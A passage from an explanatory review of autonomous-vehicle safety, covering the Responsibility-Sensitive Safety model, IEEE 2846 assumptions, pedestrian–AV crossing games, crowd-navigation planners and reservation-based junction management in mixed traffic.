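Assuming the worst about every hidden space would also make driving impossible. A car just out of sight on a main road might always be travelling fast enough to hit an AV pulling out of a side street, however far the AV can see. RSS therefore lets the AV assume that hidden road users keep to a reasonable speed, which depends on the place and on who has priority. The AV must also approach slowly enough not to surprise anyone who makes the same assumption about it.

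Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the AV assume that a child hidden behind a parked car will not run out. A designer could make the AV assume a higher speed for hidden pedestrians near a school, but the model doesn't require it. Once the child is visible, the AV has to respond like any other vehicle, though by then it may be too late to avoid a collision.

The car in front can also hide an obstacle. At 30 metres per second, an AV that can brake at 10 metres per second squared needs 45 metres to stop, even if it responds instantly. It would have to keep at least that distance to be ready for a stationary car just beyond the one it is following. RSS lets it follow more closely by assuming that the driver ahead is keeping her own safe distance. If she isn't, and swerves at the last moment, the AV may hit the stationary car. RSS does not clearly assign responsibility for this collision, because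 the AV followed the rules and the driver who broke them is not in the collision.

| Situation | What the AV must do | What it may assume about the other person |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car | Keep the safe distance, or brake | The driver won't brake harder than the limit |
| Next to a car | Stop any sideways movement towards it | The driver will correct a drift after the response time |
| At a junction, with priority | Brake for anyone already in the way, if there is room | A driver who can stop before entering will do so |
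| At a junction, without priority | Enter only if the other driver can stop in time | The driver will notice and brake |
| Pedestrian in a residential street | Stay out of her short stopping distance | She will notice and stop |
| Pedestrian at a red light | Brake if she enters with enough room | She will stay on the pavement |
| Hidden person or vehicle | Approach slowly enough for reasonable speeds | Nobody will rush out unreasonably fast |

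### Two guarantees

One of the two guarantees RSS offers is that a complying AV doesn't cause a collision. This guarantee is strong when the AV is following another car, because the AV will not hit that car as long as its driver brakes within the assumed limit and doesn't reverse. The driver ahead needs no software and doesn't have to follow any protocol. In general, however, the guarantee is partly true by definition. RSS defines a road user as responsible for an accident if it failed to make the proper response, so an AV that always makes that response can't be responsible.

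The other guarantee is that no collisions happen if everyone complies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "utopia" and prove that it holds even when some road users are hidden. The 2011 motorway proof also depends on everyone complying, but RSS is more realistic because it specifies behaviour rather than a program, so a person could comply without any equipment. However, she would always have to keep gaps of the kind calculated above and respond within the assumed time. In Esterle and colleagues' recordings, about a quarter of lane changes left less than the safe distance to the car behind, which suggests that people don't do this.

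Hasuo makes this dependence explicit by restating RSS in logical form. A rule is a pair (C, P), where C is a condition and P is a proper response. C may refer only to present quantities, such as positions and speeds, so that a computer can check it at once. Each rule has to meet two requirements:

- **Safety.** If C is true and the AV carries out P from that moment, there is no collision.
- **Responsibility.** While carrying out P, the AV itself keeps to the five principles.

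The proof of safety assumes that other vehicles act responsibly, and the responsibility requirement entitles them to assume the same of the AV. Hasuo gives a full proof of safety for two cars in a single lane. The cars are closest either at the start or when the rear car stops, so the proof only has to check those two moments. The argument for responsibility is informal because the five principles are not mathematical statements. Hasuo also says that zero accidents is unrealistic while people drive some of the cars.

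Each kind of situation needs its own rule and proof, and nobody has a complete list of situations. Hasuo therefore suggests using the rules as a supervisor. A complex planner drives while at least one rule's condition C is true. When the last condition still true is about to fail, a simple controller carries out that rule's response P. This resembles Pek and Althoff's fail-safe manoeuvre, but it uses assumptions about responsibility instead of reachable sets.

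### A proof for the turn across traffic

Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, applied this version of RSS to a turn across an oncoming lane. To show why this was needed, they cite a report that a simulated car drove dangerously at a junction even with a published RSS library supervising it, because the library essentially used the rule for following another car.

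With the AV's proper response set in advance as braking as hard as possible, a program found the condition that makes this response safe. The program started from the states to avoid, in which both cars are in the area where their paths cross, and worked backwards to find the starting positions and speeds that could never lead to those states. This took a couple of minutes.

They then tested the condition in simulation on 2,916 combinations of starting positions and speeds, running each with eight behaviours of the oncoming car, from braking at 5 metres per second squared to accelerating at 2. The cars never collided in the 2,296 combinations that satisfied the condition. Of the 620 that did not satisfy it, 558 led to a collision in at least one run, so the condition is not much stricter than it needs to be.

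However, the oncoming driver in this model always brakes when the AV enters the shared area, and the eight behaviours only describe what she does before that. Her response time is the same as the AV's, which was 0.3 seconds in the simulations. A driver who takes one second to respond travels nearly 10 metres further at 50 kilometres an hour before she begins to brake. The simulations therefore confirm the theorem, but they don't test whether the oncoming driver brakes within the assumed response time, which is the assumption most likely to fail with a human driver.

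Haydon and colleagues consider universal compliance realistic because safety software can enforce the rules in vehicles. For pedestrians, they rely on law, social pressure and very mild rules, such as not jumping onto motorways. This is reasonable on a motorway, but in a town the AV could assume very little if the rules were mild enough for everyone to obey.

### A standard list of assumptions

No regulator has set the full list of limits that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted, but in 2022 the engineering association IEEE published a standard, IEEE 2846, that specifies which assumptions about other people a safety model must include. The standard does not prescribe a particular model, so it applies to RSS and its competitors. According to IEEE's overview of the standard (IEEE, 2022), behaviour is reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate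 of occurrence".

The standard goes through common situations and lists the properties of other road users for which the designer must assume limits. When the AV follows another vehicle, the designer must assume a limit on how hard that vehicle brakes. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the examples in the overview are her top speed, how quickly she can change direction and how long she takes to respond. The crossing scenario includes people who walk against a red light, and the junction scenario includes drivers who ignore the signals, so a designer who follows the standard cannot assume that everyone obeys the law.

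The overview expresses its limits as symbols without giving them values. A companion review of 30 documents shows how widely those values could vary. It lists a maximum speed of 1.8 metres per second for people walking in a laboratory and 12.4 for people running across a junction, which is about the top speed of a world-record sprinter. An AV travelling at 36 kilometres an hour needs 2.2 seconds to stop. In that time, a pedestrian would cover 4 metres at the lower speed and 27 at the higher. Two designers could probably both satisfy the standard with cars that behave very differently near a kerb.

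The 2022 edition is still active. In May 2026, IEEE (2026) reported that an amendment, 2846a, covers additional scenarios and road users. The approved draft was already on sale, and the formal version was due that summer. In April 2025, IEEE (2025) also published IEEE 3321, a recommended practice on calibrating the limits. It explains how to decide which assumptions apply, update them as a situation develops, and choose and validate their values. IEEE does not claim that following it makes a vehicle safe. On its page, IEEE's *WG*, the working group gives the same warning about the main standard, which leaves out errors in perception and prediction.

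Eight companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, have votes in the working group. Regulators occasionally attend as observers. These companies probably know more than anyone about how people behave around AVs, but some also operate the vehicles that stricter assumptions would slow down. While finishing the standard, the group knew of only two comparable assumptions in regulation. One was a German provision that lets an AV assume the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 10 metres per second squared. In the example with both cars at 15 metres per second, this gives a gap of 40.9 metres.

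### Limits taken from recorded traffic

Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, tried to supply the missing numbers. They used almost three hours of weekday drone recordings of a road with a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, on the campus of RWTH Aachen University in Germany. The recordings included 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 vulnerable road users. A program treated each car as the ego vehicle, searched for four of the standard's scenarios and stored the values for the other road users. Certad and colleagues then took the largest value as the limit.

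| Largest value recorded (number of cases) | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Motorcyclists | Cars, vans and buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, ahead of the ego vehicle | 0.95 m/s² (3) | 2.46 m/s² (132) | 1.94 m/s² (17) | 2.01 m/s² (328) |
| Acceleration, behind the ego vehicle | 0.90 m/s² (2) | 1.79 m/s² (130) | 2.15 m/s² (20) | 2.66 m/s² (352) |
| Speed when crossing the road | 8.24 m/s (1,464) | 13.13 m/s (173) | – | – |
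| Acceleration when crossing the road | 6.45 m/s² (1,464) | 2.36 m/s² (173) | – | – |

These limits depend on rare extreme cases, and three hours of traffic contain very few. The hardest braking by a car was 2.01 metres per second squared, about a quarter of what most cars can manage, so the drone evidently recorded no car making an emergency stop in front of another. If the 328 cases were independent, the next one would have about a 1 in 329 chance of exceeding the limit. An AV in city traffic might easily follow that many cars in a few days.

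Using 2.01 as the limit in the RSS formula would be a serious mistake, because the proof requires the front car's assumed braking to be harder than the rear car's guaranteed braking, and here it is weaker. With both cars at 15 metres per second and the other values as before, the formula gives a gap of zero, when the correct gap is about 6 metres.

The pedestrian figures probably err in the other direction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues quote an estimate that the sprinter Usain Bolt accelerates at 3.09 metres per second squared. One pedestrian in Aachen apparently accelerated at more than twice that rate, but a tracking error or a cyclist labelled as a pedestrian seems more likely. Certad and colleagues warn that the two or three pedestrians walking along the road are too few to be representative, but they don't question this value. When the limit is the highest value recorded, one bad measurement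 can set it for everyone, and dangerous actions that nobody took while being recorded have no effect on it. A better estimate would need much more data and a statistical method for the tail of the distribution.

### Avoiding blame and avoiding crashes

An AV can comply with RSS and still hit people. In the earlier example, an AV travelling at 36 kilometres an hour hit a pedestrian who stepped off the kerb 10 metres ahead. At 30 kilometres an hour, it would have stopped just in time. Where the AV has priority, RSS doesn't require the lower speed and assigns responsibility to the pedestrian, which may be fair but doesn't prevent her injury.

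A designer who wants to limit liability may therefore choose different rules from one who wants to prevent injuries. Hasuo presents clear limits on liability as a major benefit of RSS, since unclear liability can discourage companies from deploying AVs. This is a good argument for having such a model, but it isn't evidence that the model prevents many crashes.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas raise the related objection that RSS does not cover collisions between two other vehicles, because it checks the AV against each vehicle separately. If an AV brakes repeatedly, the driver behind it may brake too, and a third driver may then run into her. Or the AV may cut across two lanes and startle a driver into hitting someone else. In their logic, an AV brings about such an accident if it could refrain from doing so and does not. They conclude that RSS permits AVs to facilitate accidents between others.

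The formal result covers only accidents that the AV's action would make certain, and in real traffic the outcome usually depends on other drivers too. RSS also limits how hard the AV may brake, so the third driver in the first example would have been safe if she had kept her distance. But people often don't, and nothing in RSS makes the AV take this into account, even though the information is available to it.

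The 2017 paper comes closest to addressing this in its fifth rule. If another driver fails to make her proper response, the AV must brake or swerve to avoid her whenever it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else. If a car drifts into its lane, for instance, the AV can't hold its course just because the other driver would be to blame for a crash. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave this rule out of their analysis because they find it too vague, although the 2017 paper defines it mathematically.

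The rule partly answers the objection, since it shows that RSS also addresses crashes that are someone else's fault. But it takes effect only once the situation is dangerous, and it assumes that the other person will keep accelerating or braking at the same rate. It doesn't make the AV slow down near a pedestrian who might step out, and it is meant to keep the AV out of collisions, not to prevent collisions between other people.

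The safe distance can also be used to measure danger without judging who is to blame. Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) use it this way in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, which gives formulas for 24 dangerous motorway situations, such as another car cutting in, in which the cars begin at a safe distance and then come too close. The formulas detected nearly all such events in a set of recorded drives. A safety engineer could use the same measure to count how often an AV ends up too close to other vehicles, including when the other driver was at fault.

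## Do people act differently because the vehicle is cautious?

A pedestrian can watch the AV, and her next step depends partly on what it does, even though the places she could reach are the same whether it is creeping towards her or speeding. A designer cannot control her, but it is also a mistake to assume the AV has no effect on her. If she would have made room, the AV waits unnecessarily. And if she learns that it always stops, she may walk in front of it when she would have waited for a human driver.

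### Perfect predictions and no way through

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied the freezing robot problem, in which a robot stops or makes pointless detours because its planner rejects every path through a crowd as unsafe. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that a robot can freeze even with perfect predictions of where everyone will walk, so improving predictions to narrow down each person's possible positions is not enough to solve the problem.

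Suppose five people, each half a metre wide, walk side by side down a corridor 4 metres wide. If they space themselves evenly, the gaps are 25 centimetres. A robot 40 centimetres wide coming the other way cannot fit through any of them, however good its predictions. But if two neighbours each move 10 centimetres away from the other, the gap between them grows to 45 centimetres and the robot can just pass. People routinely make room for each other like this, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed cannot find this solution.

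Trautman's remedy was to predict the people and the robot together. The software starts with the paths each of them would probably take alone. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every moment:

1 − α exp(−d/(2h²))

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the size of the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. If α is 0.99 and two paths meet, the factor is 0.01, which makes that combination very unlikely. If the paths stay far apart, the factor is close to 1 and changes almost nothing. In the most probable combination, therefore, people and the robot may both step aside a little. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination, measures again and repeats the calculation.

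Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot was roughly the size of a human torso and wore a sun hat, because customers had hardly noticed an earlier, thinner version. In 488 runs over about three months, it had to travel 6 metres through the crowd. A planner that expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. The cooperative planner did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control, even with nearly one person per square metre.

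The planner that assumed no help from people was the more dangerous one, probably because a robot that tries to avoid everybody makes large and surprising movements. In one run that Trautman describes, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

The result is good evidence that people cooperate and that a planner can use this, but it's weaker evidence about cars. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected the crowd, and a slow robot that misjudges someone does little harm. The method also assumes that its predictions describe people correctly, which Trautman and colleagues presume is false. *Frozone* (2020) is designed to reduce freezing without relying on cooperation, but only in crowds of up to one person per square metre.

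### The crossing game

A pedestrian who wants to cross a road has a reason to get in a car's way, whereas the cafeteria customers had no particular reason to get in the robot's way. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) analyses the pedestrian's choice as a game of chicken. In the original game, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. At a crossing, the pedestrian can cross or wait, and the driver can yield or keep going.

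The table gives invented figures for the seconds each person loses, with the pedestrian's figure first. She loses far more in a collision than he does.

| | Driver yields | Driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 0, 5 | 1,000,000, 10,000 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 10, 5 | 10, 0 |

Either the pedestrian waits and the driver keeps going, or the pedestrian crosses and the driver yields. Both outcomes are stable, meaning that neither person would gain by changing only their own choice. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* explains that local habit helps decide between them. Where pedestrians normally wait, drivers don't expect anyone to step out, so stepping out is more dangerous.

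The pedestrian cannot be sure that the driver will stop. If the probability that he keeps going is q, she loses q × 1,000,000 seconds on average by crossing and 10 seconds by waiting, so she should cross only if q is below 1 in 100,000. Millard-Ball argues that drivers are drunk or distracted too often for most people to take the risk, so pedestrians usually wait even when they have the right of way.

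If an AV always yields, the outcomes in the right-hand column, where the vehicle doesn't yield, can't happen. A pedestrian then loses nothing by crossing immediately and 10 seconds by waiting, so she should cross every time, as long as the AV has room to stop. The AV loses 5 seconds to each pedestrian, or five minutes on a street where 60 people do this.

Millard-Ball suggests that AVs could become slow enough in dense city centres that people walk or cycle instead. A city might welcome that, or it might put up fences and fine people for jaywalking. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) includes the fear of a penalty in the pedestrian's payoffs. If the pedestrian in the table above considers a fine as bad as a 1,000-second delay and thinks she has a 2% chance of getting one, the risk is equivalent to an average delay of 20 seconds, which makes waiting the better choice again.

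The argument depends on pedestrians recognising an AV and correctly expecting it to stop, but real AVs don't always stop. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars driving past when he tried to use a marked crossing in San Francisco. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?*, Waymo acknowledged room for improvement but didn't admit to breaking any law. A pedestrian who has had Fowler's experience would be unwise to assume that q is zero.

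### What pedestrians and drivers do

Surveys give the theory mixed support. In an Australian questionnaire with 493 participants, which *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises, people reported a stronger intention to cross in risky situations in front of AVs than in front of human drivers, and thought doing so was less risky. But in a survey of 153 people in *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), 41% said they would wait for a driverless car to stop before crossing. The figure fell to 30% when the car had an external display to communicate with pedestrians. Both surveys asked people what they thought they would do, and many of them had probably never encountered an AV.

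*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) used a real vehicle, a small AV with a safety operator on board. Each of 27 participants crossed in front of it 20 times. The AV's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, and the participants had to walk in small steps, one foot to a tile, which slowed them to a similar degree.

The AV didn't always yield. When it and the pedestrian were on course to meet, it used a model called Sequential Chicken to choose between full speed and half speed. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model, which divides the approach into steps and has both sides choose "slow" or "fast" at each one. Each side becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but is never certain to, so the other always has some reason to give way.

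Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts. That figure is a poor measure of how assertive people are, because the operator moved the AV's starting point closer after a pedestrian went first and further away after she didn't. This procedure was meant to produce close contests, and it pushes the result towards an even split. People did respond to the vehicle, which is more informative. They rarely gave way 4 metres from the meeting point, and nearly all had done so by the time they got there.

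The model best fitted the pedestrians' behaviour when it treated meeting the AV as no worse than losing 3 seconds, although a real collision should be as bad as losing millions of seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people were avoiding the discomfort of a near miss, or trusted the operator to step in. The operator made three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved all said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Three incidents are not many, but they match what the crossing game predicts. The experiment had no human-driven car for comparison, so it can't show how much of the behaviour was due to automation.

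Drivers may change less than pedestrians. In a pilot study by the British transport laboratory TRL, a few participants felt more confident about pulling out in front of an AV at a junction, but most based the decision on the size of the gap. When overtaking, participants typically waited for the oncoming vehicle to pass, whether or not it was automated. TRL notes that the sample may have had too many patient drivers. In some other experiments, however, drivers accepted shorter gaps in front of cars they believed to be automated.

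### Hesitation at four-way junctions

At an American four-way stop, whoever arrives first goes first. When two cars arrive almost together, the drivers settle who goes first with small movements, such as rolling forward a little or slowing slightly. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (February 2026) describes research by Barry Brown and colleagues on how AVs handle this.

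According to Brown, the AV drives up, stops and takes a very long time to decide whether to go. When it starts, another car sometimes starts too, so the AV stops again. The other driver can't tell what the AV will do. Caution could cause this if the AV waits for the other driver to show that she isn't going, and she takes the wait as a sign that she should go.

Brown filmed AVs in the United States. Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University rode on self-driving shuttle buses and filmed them from several angles. The researchers then searched the recordings for moments when something went wrong and annotated what each road user did. Stockholm University's account doesn't include a sample size. In a related earlier study, Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, according to the University of Copenhagen (2023).

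This method is useful for explaining how a misunderstanding develops, second by second. It cannot be used to estimate how often misunderstandings happen, because the researchers searched for interactions that went badly and people are more likely to upload a video in which something goes wrong. AV software has also changed since the older recordings were made.

Pelikan mainly argues that stopping is itself a signal, and not always a safe one. She says human interaction has no "time-out mode". She thinks an AV should detect when people are making space for it and accelerate quickly. Stockholm University's *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024) adds that human drivers can sort out a misunderstanding with a gesture, a glance or the horn, but the AVs in the videos could not.

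A controlled experiment supports part of this. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, put 50 New York drivers in a virtual-reality simulator, where each met an AV at 12 junctions without traffic lights. The AV always timed its approach to arrive at about the same moment as the driver. It then behaved in one of three ways:

- It slowed down and held a low, constant speed up to the junction, whatever the driver did.
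- It drove straight through without yielding.
- It kept adjusting to the driver, using a neural network trained on encounters between pairs of human drivers.

Drivers hesitated less and felt less stress with the AV that adjusted to them, so an AV that tries to yield every time may not be the most pleasant one to meet. However, the experiment measured drivers' experience in a simulator, where they faced no risk of injury.

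### Planning for a reaction

Yang and colleagues' AV decides again and again as the driver's behaviour unfolds. An older approach is to calculate in advance how she will react to each thing the AV might do. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues published an influential version in 2016, *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. In outline, the AV chooses its action u_AV by solving

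max R_AV(u_AV, u_H*), where u_H* = the u_H that maximises R_H(u_AV, u_H)

R_AV scores how well the outcome suits the AV, and R_H scores how well it suits the driver. For each action it considers, the AV works out which reply would give the driver the highest R_H, then picks the action that leads to the highest R_AV. The researchers estimated R_H from recorded driving by finding the preferences that best explained what people did. In one resulting plan, the AV rolled back slightly at a four-way junction so that the human driver would go first, which nobody had programmed it to do.

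In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) note that the first test with people had only eight participants, who drove in a simulator that showed the road from above. They add that most later planners of this kind have been tested only with simulated drivers. One of the most thorough later tests with people, by Li and colleagues, had 24 participants, each of whom met the AV three times.

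Scarì and colleagues therefore tested the 2016 planner more broadly. Drivers in a simulator merged onto a motorway with the AV and, for comparison, with another human driver. The researchers recorded how often merging succeeded, how safe the drivers felt, how hard they had to work and how they rated the other vehicle's driving. They conclude that measuring all four reveals important differences in drivers' experience. The success rate alone would not show, for example, whether a planner frightened people.

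A deeper problem is that the calculation assumes the driver picks her best reply. *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* (Kalantari, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar assumption by connecting a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator. Each of 32 driver-pedestrian pairs met 40 times at crossings with and without zebra markings. The car was 3 to 7 seconds away when they met, and both people were told to imagine they were late for an important meeting.

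The pairs varied greatly and did not behave like the perfectly rational players of standard game theory. A model in which people gradually build up a preference from rough guesses about each other had about 70% less prediction error than the standard model. The drivers here were all human, but there is little reason to think people become more rational when they meet an AV. A planner designed on the assumption that people always choose the best response will therefore sometimes predict them wrongly.

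### Learning who usually gives way

Two road users on course for a collision can avoid it if either of them slows down, and usually both do some of the work. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) try to learn the usual split from data in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Application to Autonomous Driving*. Their tool is the control barrier function, a number that is positive when the situation is safe and may fall only slowly as it approaches zero. In symbols, if h is that number, the rule is

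dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ sets how cautious the rule is. Suppose an AV and a human-driven car are approaching each other on a narrow street and should stay at least 10 metres apart. Then h is the gap minus 10. With γ = 0.5 per second and a gap of 30 metres, h is 20, so the two may close in on each other at no more than 10 metres per second. At 12 metres the limit is 1 metre per second.

The rule limits the combined speed of the AV and the other car but doesn't specify which has to slow down. An even split at 30 metres would allow each car 5 metres per second. If the AV planned for the worst the other driver could do, it might have to stop or back away. A responsibility-aware control barrier function instead divides the responsibility for slowing according to the scene. If drivers in the other car's position usually do most of the slowing in recordings, the AV might drive at 7 metres per second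 and leave 3 for the other driver.

Cosner and colleagues tested the method on real-world driving data. They propose using it to control AVs and to work out afterwards who failed to do their part. RSS also divides responsibility between road users, but by rules about what each ought to do. Shares of responsibility learned from data describe what people normally do, which makes for smoother driving but is a poor standard where people normally drive badly.

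The guarantee also depends on the other driver doing her share. If she approaches at 8 metres per second while the AV does 7, the gap closes at 15 metres per second, and after one second it is down to 15 metres. At that distance, it should be closing at no more than 2.5 metres per second. The AV can measure this and react, but by then it has used up much of its room.

The crossing game gives another reason to doubt shares learned from human drivers. If people come to believe that AVs always give way, they may leave more of the work of avoiding a collision to the AV than they would to another person. Shares learned from recordings of human drivers would then dangerously overestimate how much people do around an AV. An operator would have to keep measuring the shares around its own vehicles.

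### Expecting help without depending on it

The argument for counting on people to cooperate is that human traffic already works this way, and a vehicle that doesn't count on cooperation gets stuck or confuses people. But if the vehicle wrongly predicts that someone will cooperate, the person outside the vehicle may be hurt.

In the turn across the oncoming lane, the AV needs four seconds to clear the lane. Suppose a human-driven car is 50 metres away, travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. If its driver slows at just 1 metre per second squared, the car will be about 2 metres short of the AV's path when the lane clears. Most drivers would probably slow at least that much. But if the driver is reading a message and doesn't slow down, the car will reach the AV's path after 3.6 seconds, while the AV is still in the lane.

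The proposed compromise is for the AV to move forward based on how it expects others to react, but to make a separate worst-case check before it commits to a manoeuvre. Naumann and colleagues' planner works this way, and Pek and Althoff's fail-safe manoeuvres could provide the check. Suppose the oncoming car is 60 metres away. Under Koschi and Althoff's limits, the AV may not turn at once, but it can creep forward for two seconds to the edge of the oncoming lane, where it can still stop. Suppose it then needs another 2.2 seconds to clear the lane.

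If the driver responds by slowing at 2 metres per second squared, she is now 36 metres away. Even if she then accelerated as hard as the limits allow, she would need at least 2.3 seconds to arrive, so the AV can go. If she held her speed instead, she is 32 metres away and could arrive in about 2 seconds, so the AV stops at the edge and lets her pass. The AV gives her a chance to cooperate but does not depend on it. Creeping forward also shows her what the AV plans to do, which the hesitant AVs in Brown's recordings failed to do.

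Separate experiments support parts of this compromise, but none tested all of it with real drivers on a road. Pek and Althoff's 127 driving experiments showed that a real car can keep an escape manoeuvre in reserve. The cafeteria runs showed that expecting cooperation helps a slow robot, and Yang and colleagues showed that drivers prefer an AV that responds to them. Naumann and colleagues combined an escape manoeuvre with the expectation of cooperation, but only in simulation.

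The compromise should reduce freezing caused by the planner's pessimistic assumptions. It does much less to stop people from taking advantage of the AV's caution. A driver who knows the AV will stop at the edge can hold her speed, and a pedestrian who steps out early enough still goes first, because the worst-case check makes the AV yield to her.

In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox (2022) suggest that an AV may need a very small probability of not yielding in order to pose a credible threat. With the costs in the crossing table, a probability of 1 in 100,000 would be just enough to make a pedestrian wait. But Waymo alone gives about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California. If each ride included one pedestrian who crossed anyway, its cars would deliberately fail to yield about every two days. It is hard to imagine a regulator or a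 company accepting that, and the policy would deliberately abandon the safety guarantee.

Camara and Fox would also accept a milder threat, and Soni and Fox's results suggest that coming uncomfortably close may be enough. This could work for a delivery robot. At 0.2 metres per second, a vehicle that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops within about 10 centimetres, so it can unsettle someone without much danger. At 30 kilometres an hour, the same vehicle needs about 10 metres to stop.

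## What happens to automated junction schemes when some road users cannot take part?

Traffic lights often stop vehicles when nobody is crossing their path. If software drove every vehicle, a computer could let vehicles from all directions cross at once, through gaps too small for a human driver to judge. Dresner and Stone proposed such a junction in *Multiagent Traffic Management* in 2004. They assumed that software controlled all the cars, and later versions are meant to relax that assumption.

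### Booking space and time

Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, describe the scheme in full. In multi-lane spatial logic, each car reserves road for itself. Here a computer at the junction, the intersection manager, takes bookings:

1. An approaching AV sends the manager its size, its expected arrival time and speed, and the direction it wants to go.
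2. The manager divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the AV's journey to find which tiles it would occupy at each instant.
3. If nobody else has booked those tiles for those times, the manager grants the booking and tells the AV how to control its speed. Otherwise it refuses, and the AV slows down and asks again.

An AV may not enter without a booking, so a lost message delays it but can't cause a collision. The manager also adds a margin to each booking in case the AV is slightly early or late. In a simulation with three lanes on each approach and only AVs, the average delay never exceeded about 0.35 seconds.

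An AV's ordinary software would treat gaps this small as imminent collisions. In the simulation, an approaching AV therefore ignores any vehicles it detects inside the junction and relies on its booking.

### Why people cannot book

Suppose an AV needs to turn across the oncoming lane while a human-driven car is 60 metres away, travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. The car cannot send a request, but suppose its driver's phone has made the booking. At a steady speed, a car 5 metres long would reach a tile 4 metres wide after 4.3 seconds and leave it 0.65 seconds later. If the driver gently sped up or slowed down, by 1 metre per second squared, she could reach the tile after only 3.8 seconds or leave it as late as 6.5 seconds. The manager would have to keep the tile free for 2.7 seconds, about four times as long as for an AV.

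*Persistent Human Control in a Reservation-Based Autonomous Intersection Protocol* points out that existing booking schemes don't cover a person who keeps control of a partly automated car while crossing a junction, even if the car can make its own bookings.

A pedestrian at the kerb cannot send a booking request and may not yet know when she will cross. A cyclist who is already in the junction has no booking, so the junction manager treats the tiles she occupies as free. An AV that ignored everything in the junction would hit her, but one that braked for everything would also brake for vehicles scheduled to pass close by. A designer could make the AV ignore only vehicles with bookings, but stopping for the cyclist might then block tiles that other AVs had booked.

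Dresner and Stone simulated a vehicle stopping suddenly inside the junction. With six lanes on each approach and no emergency measures, the pile-up involved more than 70 vehicles. When the junction manager stopped granting bookings and broadcast a warning, the average fell to one or two. This depends on the manager detecting the problem immediately. Dresner and Stone assumed that a crashed car would send a report, which a cyclist who falls off does not do.

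### Lights for drivers, bookings for AVs

*Sharing the Road* (Dresner and Stone, 2007) had already added traffic lights for human drivers. The manager keeps free every tile that a driver with a green light could use, even if no one is there. An AV facing a red light may still cross if it can book a route through the remaining tiles.

The manager only has to predict that a driver will obey the lights, not when she will arrive. But relying on lights gives up most of the benefit. If all lanes from one direction have a green light, AVs facing a red light can only turn right, which in right-hand traffic crosses nobody's path. The AVs gain almost nothing where human drivers may already turn right on red.

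The alternative is to give a green light to one lane at a time, which leaves more of the junction for AVs. But with 12 lanes and ten seconds for each, a driver who just missed her green light would wait nearly two minutes for the next. In a simulation with 5% human drivers, this method greatly reduced the average delay, but the human drivers waited much longer than the AVs and, in light traffic, longer than they would have at ordinary lights.

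The simulated drivers kept two seconds behind the vehicle in front and stopped at a yellow light whenever they could. None of them ran a red light, so the simulations measure delay when drivers obey the signals but not the risk from drivers who disobey them. A driver who ran a red light could enter tiles booked by AVs that were ignoring the vehicles in front of them.

### Detecting which lanes contain drivers

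Sharon and Stone (2017) note in *A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections* that the earlier scheme gives little or no improvement until at least 90% of vehicles are AVs. Their hybrid scheme adds a sensor to each lane. If the sensor counts more vehicles than have asked for bookings, the junction manager assumes that the lane contains a human driver. If the numbers match, the manager may let other AVs cross that lane's path even when that lane has a green light. An AV whose maker hasn't adopted the scheme counts as a human driver.

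The hybrid scheme assumes that human drivers obey the lights and don't change lanes near the junction. Sharon and Stone simulated a junction with three lanes on each approach, where 60% of vehicles went straight on, 20% turned left and 20% turned right. They ran each setting for 20 simulated hours. The table shows how many vehicles per hour got through when 600 per hour were due to arrive in each lane, a total of 7,200.

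| Share of AVs | One permitted direction per lane | More flexible lanes |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary lights) | 4,989 | 6,242 |
| 1% | 5,013 | 6,239 |
| 10% | 5,065 | 6,309 |
| 50% | 5,367 | 6,514 |

When each lane allowed only one direction, 10% AVs increased the flow by only 1.5%, and 50% increased it by about 8%. Letting vehicles choose between directions in some lanes increased it by 25% without any AVs, so a city could gain more from repainting its lane arrows than from AVs at these levels. AVs had shorter delays even when they made up only 1% of traffic.

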